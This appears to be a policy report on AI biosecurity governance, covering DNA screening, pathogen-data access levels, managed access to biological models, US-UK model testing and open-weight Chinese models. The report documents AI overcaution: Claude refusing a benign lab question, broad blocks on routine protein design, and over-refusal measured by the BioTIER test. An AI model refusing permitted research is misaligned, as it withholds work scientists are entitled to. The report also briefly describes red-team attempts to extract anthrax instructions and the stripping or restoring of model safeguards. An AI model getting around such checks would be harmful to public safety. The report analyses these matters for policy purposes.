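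A DNA supplier also has better information than a chatbot's classifier. The supplier has the exact sequence and can check the customer's identity, while the classifier has to infer a user's purpose from a few sentences, which it often couldn't do in Anthropic's September misuse cases. Screening disrupts honest scientists' work much less, too. The polyester laboratory would spend a little time on an order form, whereas a broad block on protein design could weaken the laboratory's main tool for the whole project.

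These reasons support screening DNA more strongly than they support dropping limits on models. Gronvall told *Science* that there are many ways to alter a pathogen without making its DNA from scratch, and she considers screening one measure among many, alongside vaccines and prepared hospitals. A model can also help with parts of a project that involve no DNA order. Screening also has gaps. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without saying so publicly.

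Even supporters expect incomplete coverage for some years. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a strategy from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also aims for 90% to identify worrying sequences in realistic tests, and for malicious buyers to be unable to tell which suppliers are lax. The government's public list of approved suppliers works somewhat against that last goal, but a funded laboratory could hardly follow the rule without a list.

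### The open letter of June 2026

AI companies have asked Congress to close the gap for private buyers. *Open Letter* (2026), published by the trade magazine GEN on June 3, calls for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did Nobel laureates, former security officials and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The foundation helped organise the letter.

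The signatories argue that AI may erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons out of most people's reach. They also want suppliers to keep records of orders. Investigators could use these records to connect orders that look harmless on their own, and buyers who know their orders are traceable may be less likely to misuse them. The signatories also ask for a single national standard in place of differing state laws.

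An AI company could easily sign the letter, because someone else would do the screening. Anthropic, at least, was not simply passing the job on, since it proposed binding duties for AI developers in the same month. The DNA manufacturers' signatures are better evidence that the proposal is workable, because the manufacturers would have to carry it out. They also have a commercial reason to support it, since firms that currently screen compete with firms that save money by not screening. The White House recognises this problem in its November policy.

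### When an AI design doesn't match the list

Most screening compares DNA orders with a list of known dangerous sequences. According to the Congressional Research Service, an AI model can design a sequence that differs from anything on the list, and NIST has warned that current tools could miss some worrying designs. Mehta and Hopkins write that list-based screening may therefore quickly become obsolete.

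DNA suppliers were already arguing about the limits of screening lists in 2009. Two large companies proposed a fast automatic check against a preselected list that they would keep updating, while a rival group of firms wanted human experts to examine the closest matches to each order. The list was cheaper but less thorough, and its backers withdrew the proposal within months. Human review was expensive, though, and falling DNA prices left less money to pay for it. Screening for what a sequence does, and not only what it resembles, faces a similar problem, because someone has to spend time checking each false alarm.

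The objection is serious, but it supports improving the screening more than abandoning it. The November policy has NIST maintain an algorithm as well as a list, and regular tests should show where the screeners fail. The check on the customer doesn't depend on the sequence. A new design also may not work, and the Congressional Research Service points out that someone has to make and test an AI-generated sequence to learn whether it does anything. But that also means a dangerous design could pass the screener without anyone knowing what it does.

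This is also the best reason to keep some limits on models. If a screener misses a design, the developer's safeguards may be the only earlier chance to stop it. Exempting computational work is therefore easier to defend for enzymes than for new viruses, but the July policy treats them alike.

### Screening bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require private-sector screening. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law when NTI reviewed them in mid-November.

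NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and cover every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers, whether or not the buyer has a federal grant. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test the screeners, including with AI-designed sequences. A statute would also last longer than the November policy, which a future president could revise or withdraw, as Trump did with Biden's AI order.

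Regulation could favour the largest suppliers, because they can most easily afford to comply. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that outside screening services and public NIST standards would help, since a small supplier could then buy screening instead of building its own system. Lawmakers in California and New York have also introduced screening bills, so a federal delay could produce the mix of state rules that the letter's signatories wanted to avoid.

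These bills would extend the duties of DNA suppliers but place none on AI developers. Another Senate bill, S. 3952, includes a proposal to guard against the unintended use of AI to develop biological and chemical threats. The June letter's signatories asked Congress to act in its current session, which ends in early January 2027. A sponsor will have to reintroduce any of these bills that has not passed by then.

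## Pathogen data and specialised biological models

The White House's July research policy does not stop a funded laboratory from training a biological AI model and using it to design new organisms on a computer. Company classifiers don't cover that work either, because a laboratory can download a model such as Evo 2 and run it on its own machines. Control over these models depends on the developer's earlier choices about which data to train on, which parts of the model to release, and whether to host the model instead of letting users download it. Federal law barely regulates these choices, and the most detailed proposals for regulating them come from universities and think tanks.

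### Why chatbot safeguards don't fit

A chatbot can refuse a request for help with a weapon because the request is in ordinary language, which often reveals the user's intent. Evo 2 works with DNA sequences, and a vaccine designer and an attacker could enter the same stretch of viral DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that refusal training therefore transfers poorly to biological models, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

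Many developers of these models work in universities, where publishing the whole tool is normal. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and closely examined 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, though this figure is rough because it covers only a subset of the 57. The analysis also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could get it, which suggests that developers seldom weigh the danger when deciding what to release.

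Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a review by the research group Epoch AI of about 370 biological models. Fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications documented a safeguard, such as a safety test, an access control or the removal of risky training data. Many of the models may not have needed one, since some, such as tools for designing industrial enzymes, pose little risk. But the review shows that outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer considered whether safeguards were needed.

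Controls on training data are promising because specialised biological models depend heavily on that data. The National Academies expect biological tools to keep learning from large datasets, since scientists don't know the underlying rules of much of biology. AlphaFold, for example, learned from roughly 150,000 known protein structures before it could predict hundreds of millions more.

### Federal rules in force

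Existing federal rules on biological data mostly protect patients' privacy or keep American data away from rival governments. They were not written to prevent someone from training a dangerous model, so any such effect is incidental.

NIH's Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes holds genetic and health data from research participants. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe how access rules tighten as the data become more sensitive. For higher-risk datasets, a scientist must accept a restricted-use agreement and get approval from a data access committee. The most sensitive data stay in a cloud system, where scientists can analyse but not download them.

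In 2025 NIH applied the same concern to AI. It told scientists to keep generative models trained on controlled human genomic data within the approved project, because a model can reproduce parts of its training data. The restriction protects the people whose genomes are in the database, so it covers a harmless model of heart disease trained on that data but not a model trained only on viruses.

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect in April 2025, is mainly a counterintelligence measure. It bars transactions that would give certain countries, including China and Russia, or people and companies tied to them, access to the genomic data of more than 100 Americans. The rule covers data even with the names removed, which a privacy law might exempt, because a foreign intelligence service may be able to work out whose data they are. It exempts work under federal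 grants and contracts, though NIH separately barred institutions in these countries from its controlled-access databases that month. The rule's definition of human biological data expressly excludes pathogen data found in human samples.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department also put export controls on some advanced laboratory instruments used to analyse cells and proteins. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the purpose was to limit rival countries' access to the data these instruments produce. The controls apply to the machines, so an American laboratory that owns one can still publish its measurements.

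Suppose a laboratory measures how thousands of mutations help a human virus escape antibodies, and wants to post the results online. The results contain no patient data, so neither NIH's privacy rules nor the Justice Department's rule applies. Export law might apply before the results are published, but it would no longer apply once they were posted online. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found no government-wide framework for judging whether such data could help train a dangerous model.

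### What happens when developers leave data out

Some developers have made that judgement themselves. The developers of ESM3 and the original Evo left some viral data out of training. The developers of Evo 2 did the same, excluding the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. This limited the released model, which did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026).

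Excluding data on viruses that infect humans from Evo 2's training didn't stop other people from restoring some of the ability. Several of the same researchers trained the model further on sequences from these viruses. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Chan and colleagues say the added data covered 110 viruses and call the resulting ability modest.

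Identifying a variant that escapes immunity is also much easier than designing a working virus. Chan and colleagues write that no published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and then shown in the laboratory that it works. But the gap is narrowing. Researchers have used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked.

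Filtering can also fail without any retraining. In tests that Chan and colleagues describe, ESM3 often reconstructed known hazardous proteins when given part of the sequence and structure, even though its developers had removed relevant data. This is weaker evidence of uplift, because someone who has part of a known protein may be able to look up the rest. But the tests show that developers can't assume a model lacks an ability just because they removed the most obvious data.

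A newer method, weight locking, changes a model's weights so that ordinary retraining restores less of the missing ability. Attackers who understood the method still recovered some of that ability. Chan and colleagues recommend weight locking only as a supplement.

As with the original Evo, leaving data out does little against a skilled group that has both the weights and the missing data. A developer who publishes the weights can't control who has them, so the availability of the data matters more.

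### Proposed: Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026, researchers published a proposal in *Science* for controlling new pathogen data before it reaches AI developers. The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from it. Despite their similar name, these levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, so data from a level 3 laboratory would not automatically be BDL-3. No agency has adopted the scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues set out a detailed version that concentrates on viruses.

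| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with activity logs, download limits and checks for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, survival in the environment and evasion of tests, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity, with physical security keys and hidden markers for tracing leaks |
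| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, severity, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more transmissible, more severe or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in what the proposal calls a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. English health researchers already use a system of this kind, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. The weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay in the environment. Otherwise, a scientist could follow every restriction on the data and still publish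 a model trained on it.

Much of the proposal is about protecting scientists from slow or arbitrary decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues point to NIH's privacy committees, which can take months to answer a request and whose decisions are hard or impossible to appeal. They want a guaranteed deadline for decisions on classification and access, though they don't suggest a number of days. Scientists could appeal these decisions to an independent body. They don't want NIH to be the final judge, because it funds much of the research and may not be objective about its risks.

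Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. These rules would also cover private laboratories, which the 2026 grant conditions mostly do not cover. If Congress moved slowly, NIH could start with rules for the scientists it funds.

If a laboratory wanted to measure how a human virus escapes antibodies, its lead scientist would classify the project before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would review the classification by the deadline, and the Board itself would handle the most worrying kinds of experiment. If the project was classified as BDL-3, the data would go into a secure environment, and other scientists could apply to use them there.

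The boundary between the top two levels could cause trouble because BDL-4 includes data on variants "demonstrated" to be more dangerous, and a laboratory may not know whether it has found one until the experiment is over. The Board would need a way to move data up a level partway through a project without stopping the work for weeks.

Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older research policies for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", because people answer that question differently, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They acknowledge that the categories are preliminary and want the Board to replace them with objective rules that name virus families, types of data and amounts. Until those rules are written, it is hard to judge how many laboratories the scheme would affect.

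### Proposed: managed access to biological tools

Data controls don't help with a model that already has a dangerous ability. For that problem, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes rules on who may use a tool and in what form. NTI published the framework in January 2026 after interviews with tool developers, funders and other experts. It is voluntary guidance for developers, funders and the platforms that host models.

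The framework distinguishes between releasing a model's code, its training data and its weights. The code shows how the model is built, which may be enough for other scientists to judge the method. A skilled group that also has the training data can build an equivalent model if it can afford the computing power. A user with the weights and the code has the finished model and can alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

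A developer can also keep all three and let people use the model through an online interface, where the developer can watch for suspicious use and withdraw access. Carter and Butchello would therefore apply less strict checks to users of a hosted tool than to people who want to download it. Of their four risk levels, only the lowest, for tools with very little potential for misuse, would allow full release to everyone. At the other levels, users would have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter criteria for riskier tools.

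A hosted model could serve a university laboratory in a poor country better than a download, because the laboratory would not need its own computers to run a large model. Carter and Butchello make fair access one of their two main principles and ask platforms to publish their criteria for users and apply them consistently. They point to GISAID, an influenza database where users register with an institutional email address. Such a check is easy to run, but it could exclude an independent scientist and would not stop an insider.

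Companies such as OpenAI can pay staff to check their customers, but a graduate student who releases a protein model usually can't. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing for developers who manage access properly. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues go further and recommend a federal platform that would host and monitor such tools. The platform would give the government influence over access to biological models without a law on what the models may do. It would also let a federal agency see what scientists are working on, so the scheme would need limits on how officials could use that information.

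### Proposed: "if-then" thresholds

Both proposals require someone to decide how dangerous a dataset or tool is, and that judgement will change as models improve. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026), which the research organisation RAND published on December 8, sets out a framework that links particular hazardous abilities to policy responses chosen in advance. If a tool reaches a threshold, the matching response follows. The framework also includes steps that officials can take beforehand to prepare.

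Hypothetically, officials might agree that once a model can reliably predict which changes make a virus spread more easily, its developer should stop offering downloads and verify users. Agreeing on this beforehand would avoid an argument during a crisis and let developers know what to expect. The government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, with no published threshold that Anthropic could have checked beforehand.

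Berke and colleagues note that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds work similarly, but Anthropic sets them for its own models. RAND can't make thresholds binding either, so crossing one would have no legal effect unless an agency or Congress adopted them.

Some specialists support the approach. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop whose participants favoured concrete triggers with preset responses over broad hypothetical scenarios. They also wanted institutions to work together on measuring AI's effect on biosecurity, which matters because thresholds depend on reliable tests. Another RAND report's lead author told Axios in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026), which,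 if true, leaves time to agree on responses.

The main difficulty with open models is that testers may discover a dangerous ability after the developer has published the weights, when the planned response comes too late. To address this, the National Academies recommended an "if-then" strategy in 2025 that involves monitoring datasets as well as abilities. If someone assembles a dataset that could teach a model a dangerous ability, officials would start watching for that ability before the model exists. A data-based trigger would cause more false alarms, because many datasets never lead to a capable model, but it would leave time to act.

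### Bills to make biological data easier to use

Congress is considering several bills on biological data, but their main purpose is to help American scientists train better models. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up to study the field, has promoted two of them.

The Web of Biological Data Act, introduced in June 2026, would have the Energy Department build a single entry point to biological datasets, especially those that the government funds or manages. A national laboratory would start a pilot within two years and complete the system within five. NSCEB's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $340 million over the first three years and $80 million a year after that. The commission argues for the system on competitive grounds, saying that China uses public American data while closing off its own.

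The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would direct NIST to develop definitions and standards so that developers can combine datasets from different laboratories. Representatives Ro Khanna and Jay Obernolte introduced the House version in March, according to U.S. Congress' *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026). Some federally funded research would also have to produce data that meet minimum requirements for use in AI, according to NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026). This grant condition would be meant to make the data more useful, not to restrict who gets them.

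Neither bill had reached a committee vote when Sherwood-Randall and colleagues reviewed them in August, and both will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass them. The bills' aims are partly compatible with those of the data levels. Common standards would make it easier to label risky data, and a single entry point would be a natural place to check users. The Web of Biological Data bill also calls for regular outside reviews of the system's cybersecurity. But clean, standardised data also make it easier for anyone who obtains them to train a harmful model, and security against hackers doesn't settle which scientists should have access. Congress could add risk levels to the system before the Energy Department builds it, which would be easier than restricting a database that thousands of scientists already use.

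### Open science and data that are already public

The most obvious objection to data controls is that they come too late. GenBank and other large sequence databases are open, and no American law could recall the copies that people around the world already have. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and propose to regulate only newly created data.

That concession weakens the case for controlling data at the lower levels more than at the higher ones. Scientists have already published many viral sequences, so managed access to new BDL-1 sequences would add little protection, at least for well-studied viruses. BDL-1 would also cover plant viruses, and crop scientists might reasonably question why they have to register. Data at the higher levels come from experiments that show what particular mutations do, which take money and expertise, and much of this work has yet to be done. Sherwood-Randall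 and colleagues write that a small number of laboratories hold most pathogen sequence and function data, under varying access rules, which would make new controls more practical.

The case for the higher levels also depends on Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that a model needs experimental data to learn what makes a virus dangerous, because the link between a genome and its effects is so complicated. This may be wrong, and they acknowledge that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will grow and spread. If larger models can do this reliably, restricting new experimental results would achieve much less, and the levels would need revision. Researchers could test the assumption by training models with and without particular datasets, and it would be sensible to do that before Congress makes the scheme law.

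Restrictions would hinder legitimate research. Scientists check one another's work by rerunning it, which is harder if the data can't leave a secure computer. Small laboratories would struggle most, because secure environments with enough computing power to train AI are expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay to build a shared one, which users' fees would then support. Academics have already objected strongly to limits on access, pressing Google DeepMind to release more of AlphaFold 3.

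The restrictions would hinder research most during an outbreak, when many laboratories need data on the same dangerous virus at once. The proposal would lift them for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That exception would help only if it took effect within days, without a long debate about what counts as significant. It would also make the data permanently public when they are most sensitive, so the controls would cover less data after each major outbreak.

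Data controls could also let developers release more models in full. If the most hazardous experimental data were hard to get, developers would have less reason to fear that someone would add them to a published model. This argument is strongest for narrow rules on new data at BDL-3 and BDL-4, with a fixed deadline and a real right of appeal. Applying the same rules to every viral sequence would burden far more scientists to protect information that is mostly public already.

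## How far US influence reaches abroad and into private research

The US government affects foreign laboratories and privately funded scientists mainly because a few American companies sell the same AI models to nearly everyone. It has this effect even though an American law on pathogen data would not bind a laboratory in Britain or China, and US grant conditions don't bind most privately funded scientists. Its influence is strongest over the newest commercial models and weakest over models that anyone can download.

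### How a US decision travels

US influence reaches foreign and private researchers most directly when a company sells one version of a product worldwide. The export order of June 2026 named only foreign nationals, yet Anthropic shut down two models for everyone, including private American firms that no agency funds. Anthropic then trained a hacking classifier with the government's help, and Fable returned with it in every country where Anthropic sells the model. Both cases began with cybersecurity, and there is no documented case of a federal agency changing a biology classifier this way. If one did, scientists abroad would get the change at the same time as Americans.

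Foreign scientists also depend on American cloud services, sometimes even to use Chinese models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a blog post on bede.im by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, compares Claude with four Chinese models. Quick works at the University of Birmingham in Britain, and the two reached all the models through OpenRouter, an American marketplace that passes requests to whoever hosts a model. The US government did not interfere with the test, but it could have ordered American hosts to cut off access. Such an order would not have affected a laboratory that had already downloaded the models.

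US-first access usually means a delay for foreign users. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in September, a foreign vaccine group had to wait, regardless of who funded its research.

Companies also copy one another, and this route is the hardest to trace. According to OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, a summary of a Financial Times report, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all stepping up biological testing and access controls. Some of the similarity comes from shared tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a common set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and a laboratory study that the Forum, an industry body, is funding with Sentinel Bio. Developers have also begun to publish their scores on BioTIER, the American non-profit SecureBio's test of biology refusals, as *Beam Model Technical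 Report* (2026) does for Beam.

A Chinese model might pick up American refusals by accident. US investigators have found that Chinese developers distilled American models, and a model trained on another model's answers could learn some of its refusals as well as its skills. Nobody has shown this for biology, and there is no documented case of a foreign developer adopting a biology safeguard because a US agency had pressed an American company for it.

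### The request about British testing

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and leading companies have let it test models before release, though it has no legal power to make them do so (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story in The Star, describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax.

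On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

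The American official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with what happened in the spring. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Either US agencies had finished their own tests very quickly, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

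Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI when the request became public. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, so it is unclear whether it was responding to this request or following its existing arrangement with the government on Mythos. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the reports don't establish that it withheld anything.

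The White House dropped the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before AISI got its access back, and they warn that it can no longer take that access for granted. Their count apparently starts with Politico's story, so AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for longer. Britain was preparing to push for tougher AI security and for international regulation, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

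The White House cited the security of American systems, and Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, links the request to worries about cyberattacks. But AISI lost access to the whole model, so it could not test the biology safeguards either. Meanwhile, Anthropic was giving Mythos 5.1 with looser biology limits to approved American life scientists, who were therefore using a model that the world's best-funded government testers had not examined before release. No public evidence suggests that any biology safeguard was weaker as a result, though AISI would have been well placed to check.

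Like the limits on GPT-5.6, this was legally only a request, but Anthropic still needed the government's cooperation to sell Mythos abroad.

### Britain's own influence

Britain influences American safeguards mostly through expertise. The British government has backed AISI with £360 million, far more than its American counterpart gets. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with the British and American institutes to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI credited the British testers with finding flaws in its protections against biological misuse, some of which it then fixed. When an American company improves a safeguard after government testing, the British government may therefore have contributed more than the American one.

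The two institutes also work together, which makes their influence harder to separate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on their joint test of the Chinese model's hacking abilities. The test did not cover biology. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so the White House could not have kept it from the British testers.

On October 24, less than two weeks after the reversal, the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The announced total is up to £300 million, of which £100 million is government funding. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing power and credits for using its models, and Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in credits, access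 and technical support. The companies are therefore mostly contributing the use of their own products, which costs them less than the stated value.

Access to the models may matter more than the credits. OpenAI will give the lab its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense, and Anthropic has promised "trusted model access". Google DeepMind will look to provide similar access, and the British company Basecamp Research will contribute its biological models. British scientists will therefore have a way to use less restricted American models without each university applying separately, though the government has not yet said which scientists outside the lab will be eligible.

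The lab is an independent non-profit and won't regulate anyone, but it will influence biology limits because its scientists can show the companies which safeguards hinder vaccine work. It will also work with Britain's medicines regulator on rules for AI-designed medicines. However, its two largest corporate backers are American, and an order like the one in June could cut the lab off from their models in a day. The announcement mentions no exemption from US export law.

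### Rival sources of the same restrictions

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) states that these duties are putting companies under growing pressure to formalise their work on biological risk. Companies can sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply, and signatories must examine risks that include chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

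The code lets each company decide how much risk it will accept. Like NIST's draft guidance, it does not specify which virology questions a model should refuse, but it is backed by a law whose fines were due to begin in August 2026.

California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. So once Anthropic has published a commitment to protect models above a certain biological threshold, dropping that protection could be illegal in California, even if no official asked for the protection. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar disclosure duties starting in January 2027.

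China's main statement on the subject is its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards body revised in September 2025. It lists the spread of knowledge about biological weapons among the dangers of AI. Firmer rules may follow. As GLM-5.2 closed in on American models in July 2026, policy analysts thought China might soon change its approach to open models (Shen 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Whatever Beijing's reason, such a restriction would limit what open models offer the world's biologists more than anything Washington has done.

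These rules make it hard to attribute a safeguard to the US government based on timing alone. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, both with biology safeguards, in August 2025. The EU's duties began that month, more than half a year after Trump revoked Biden's order. Although this timing points to EU influence, both companies had published their own biological risk thresholds well before then.

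Earlier events don't settle who influenced whom either. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, a month before Biden's order, which suggests that it acted independently. But in July, Anthropic and six other companies had promised the White House that they would test their models for risks, including biological ones. The companies, the White House and European lawmakers were all discussing the same danger then, and each could have influenced the others.

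Where a restriction applies is a better guide to its origin than when it began. Neither the EU nor California had any reason to want the September limit on Mythos 5.1. Fable's biology classifier applies worldwide, which is consistent with a US federal, EU or California rule, or with no rule at all. None of these laws told Anthropic to divert routine protein design to a weaker model. At most they required the company to have a plan, and Anthropic chose how broad to make the block.

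### Models that anyone can download

All these governments have much less control over open models, because users can remove the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users won't have the skill or motive to do this, but that determined attackers are a concern.

Many open models refuse little even before anyone tampers with them. The BioTIER test has 542 questions written by 15 specialists with doctorates. A model should refuse 398 hazardous ones when an ordinary user asks, and should always answer the other 144. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results from 52 models by ten developers. Some models refused almost all of the hazardous questions and others fewer than 10%, but no open model refused as many as half.

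The federal test of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 had similar results, though CAISI warned that they might differ on Z.ai's hosted service. A company can add a classifier to a service it hosts, so GLM-5.2 may be more restrictive on Z.ai's website than as a download. Neither test measured whether the answers would help someone make a weapon.

SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. As with GLM-5.2, the argument is weaker for the newest abilities, because open models still trail closed ones. SecureBio puts the gap at around four months. In April, CAISI, the federal centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 trailed by eight months. Both figures describe overall ability, and the gap in biology could be larger or smaller.

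If they are roughly right, a strict limit on a new American model keeps its extra ability from attackers for less than a year. That delay is useful if governments use the time. The federal rules on DNA screening, for example, don't take full effect until October 2027. Companies that describe their safeguards as a permanent barrier are overstating what they can do alone.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) criticizes restrictions on open models. It argues that limiting publication does not address the underlying weakness, because researchers have also stripped safeguards from closed models that customers can retrain. The comparison is flawed because a company that hosts a model can inspect what customers do and cut them off. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that restricting American developers is unlikely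 to keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.

International agreement on what developers should leave out of training could help more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open models a shared international concern and says that filtering training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Filtering has the weaknesses that Evo 2 revealed, and the US government can't impose it on a Chinese company. But a Chinese developer might still accept it, because a pandemic would harm China too.

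### The House report on Chinese models

American companies already use Chinese models widely. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*. They found that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

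The report attributes the trend of US companies using Chinese open-weight models to cost, ease of customisation and performance close to that of the best American models. Its main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. These tasks would not normally trigger a biology classifier, so the firms would probably have chosen Chinese models even if American ones had no biology limits.

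The report also illustrates how little export controls do about a model that is already public. The Commerce Department has put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the company but doesn't stop an American laboratory from downloading its models. The chairs estimate that someone could strip the safeguards from the newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

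The chairs recommend building American open models and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The ban would apply to private companies through their contracts, and only for the work it covers, so a biotechnology firm with no federal business could keep using Chinese models. A contractor that studies pathogens for an agency might lose access to Chinese models while an American model's classifier still blocked its questions, and would then need vetted access even more.

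### Private laboratories and foreign suppliers

For a laboratory without federal money, the rules set by the company that supplies its AI model often matter more than the government's. Anthropic's classifier applies to the laboratory as it does to any other customer. Export orders also apply, regardless of who funds the research.

This leaves a lot to the companies' discretion. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic blocked the worrying research it described in September voluntarily, and sees no legal guardrails behind that decision. The claim about guardrails is slightly too strong, because US law bans the development of biological weapons, but the ban doesn't require an AI company to notice such work. If Anthropic blocks a private laboratory, the laboratory can switch to a more permissive company or run an open model, and no grant officer will review the switch.

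A European company that wants to sell synthetic DNA to federally funded American scientists has a commercial reason to meet the American screening standard, if the US government will certify it, and may then screen every order the same way. A supplier that sells only to customers outside the United States has no such reason. Similarly, a foreign AI developer can ignore American purchasing rules unless it wants to sell to American agencies.

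### Do restrictions drive scientists to Chinese models?

The best documented case in biology is Constantinides and Quick's comparison of Claude with four Chinese models. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked how a soap-like plant compound helps remove human cells from clinical samples before scientists analyse the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All four Chinese models answered, and Quick graded their reports between 60% and 85%. The best two matched or beat the 75% he gave the older Claude Opus 5, and one of those two reports cost five cents.

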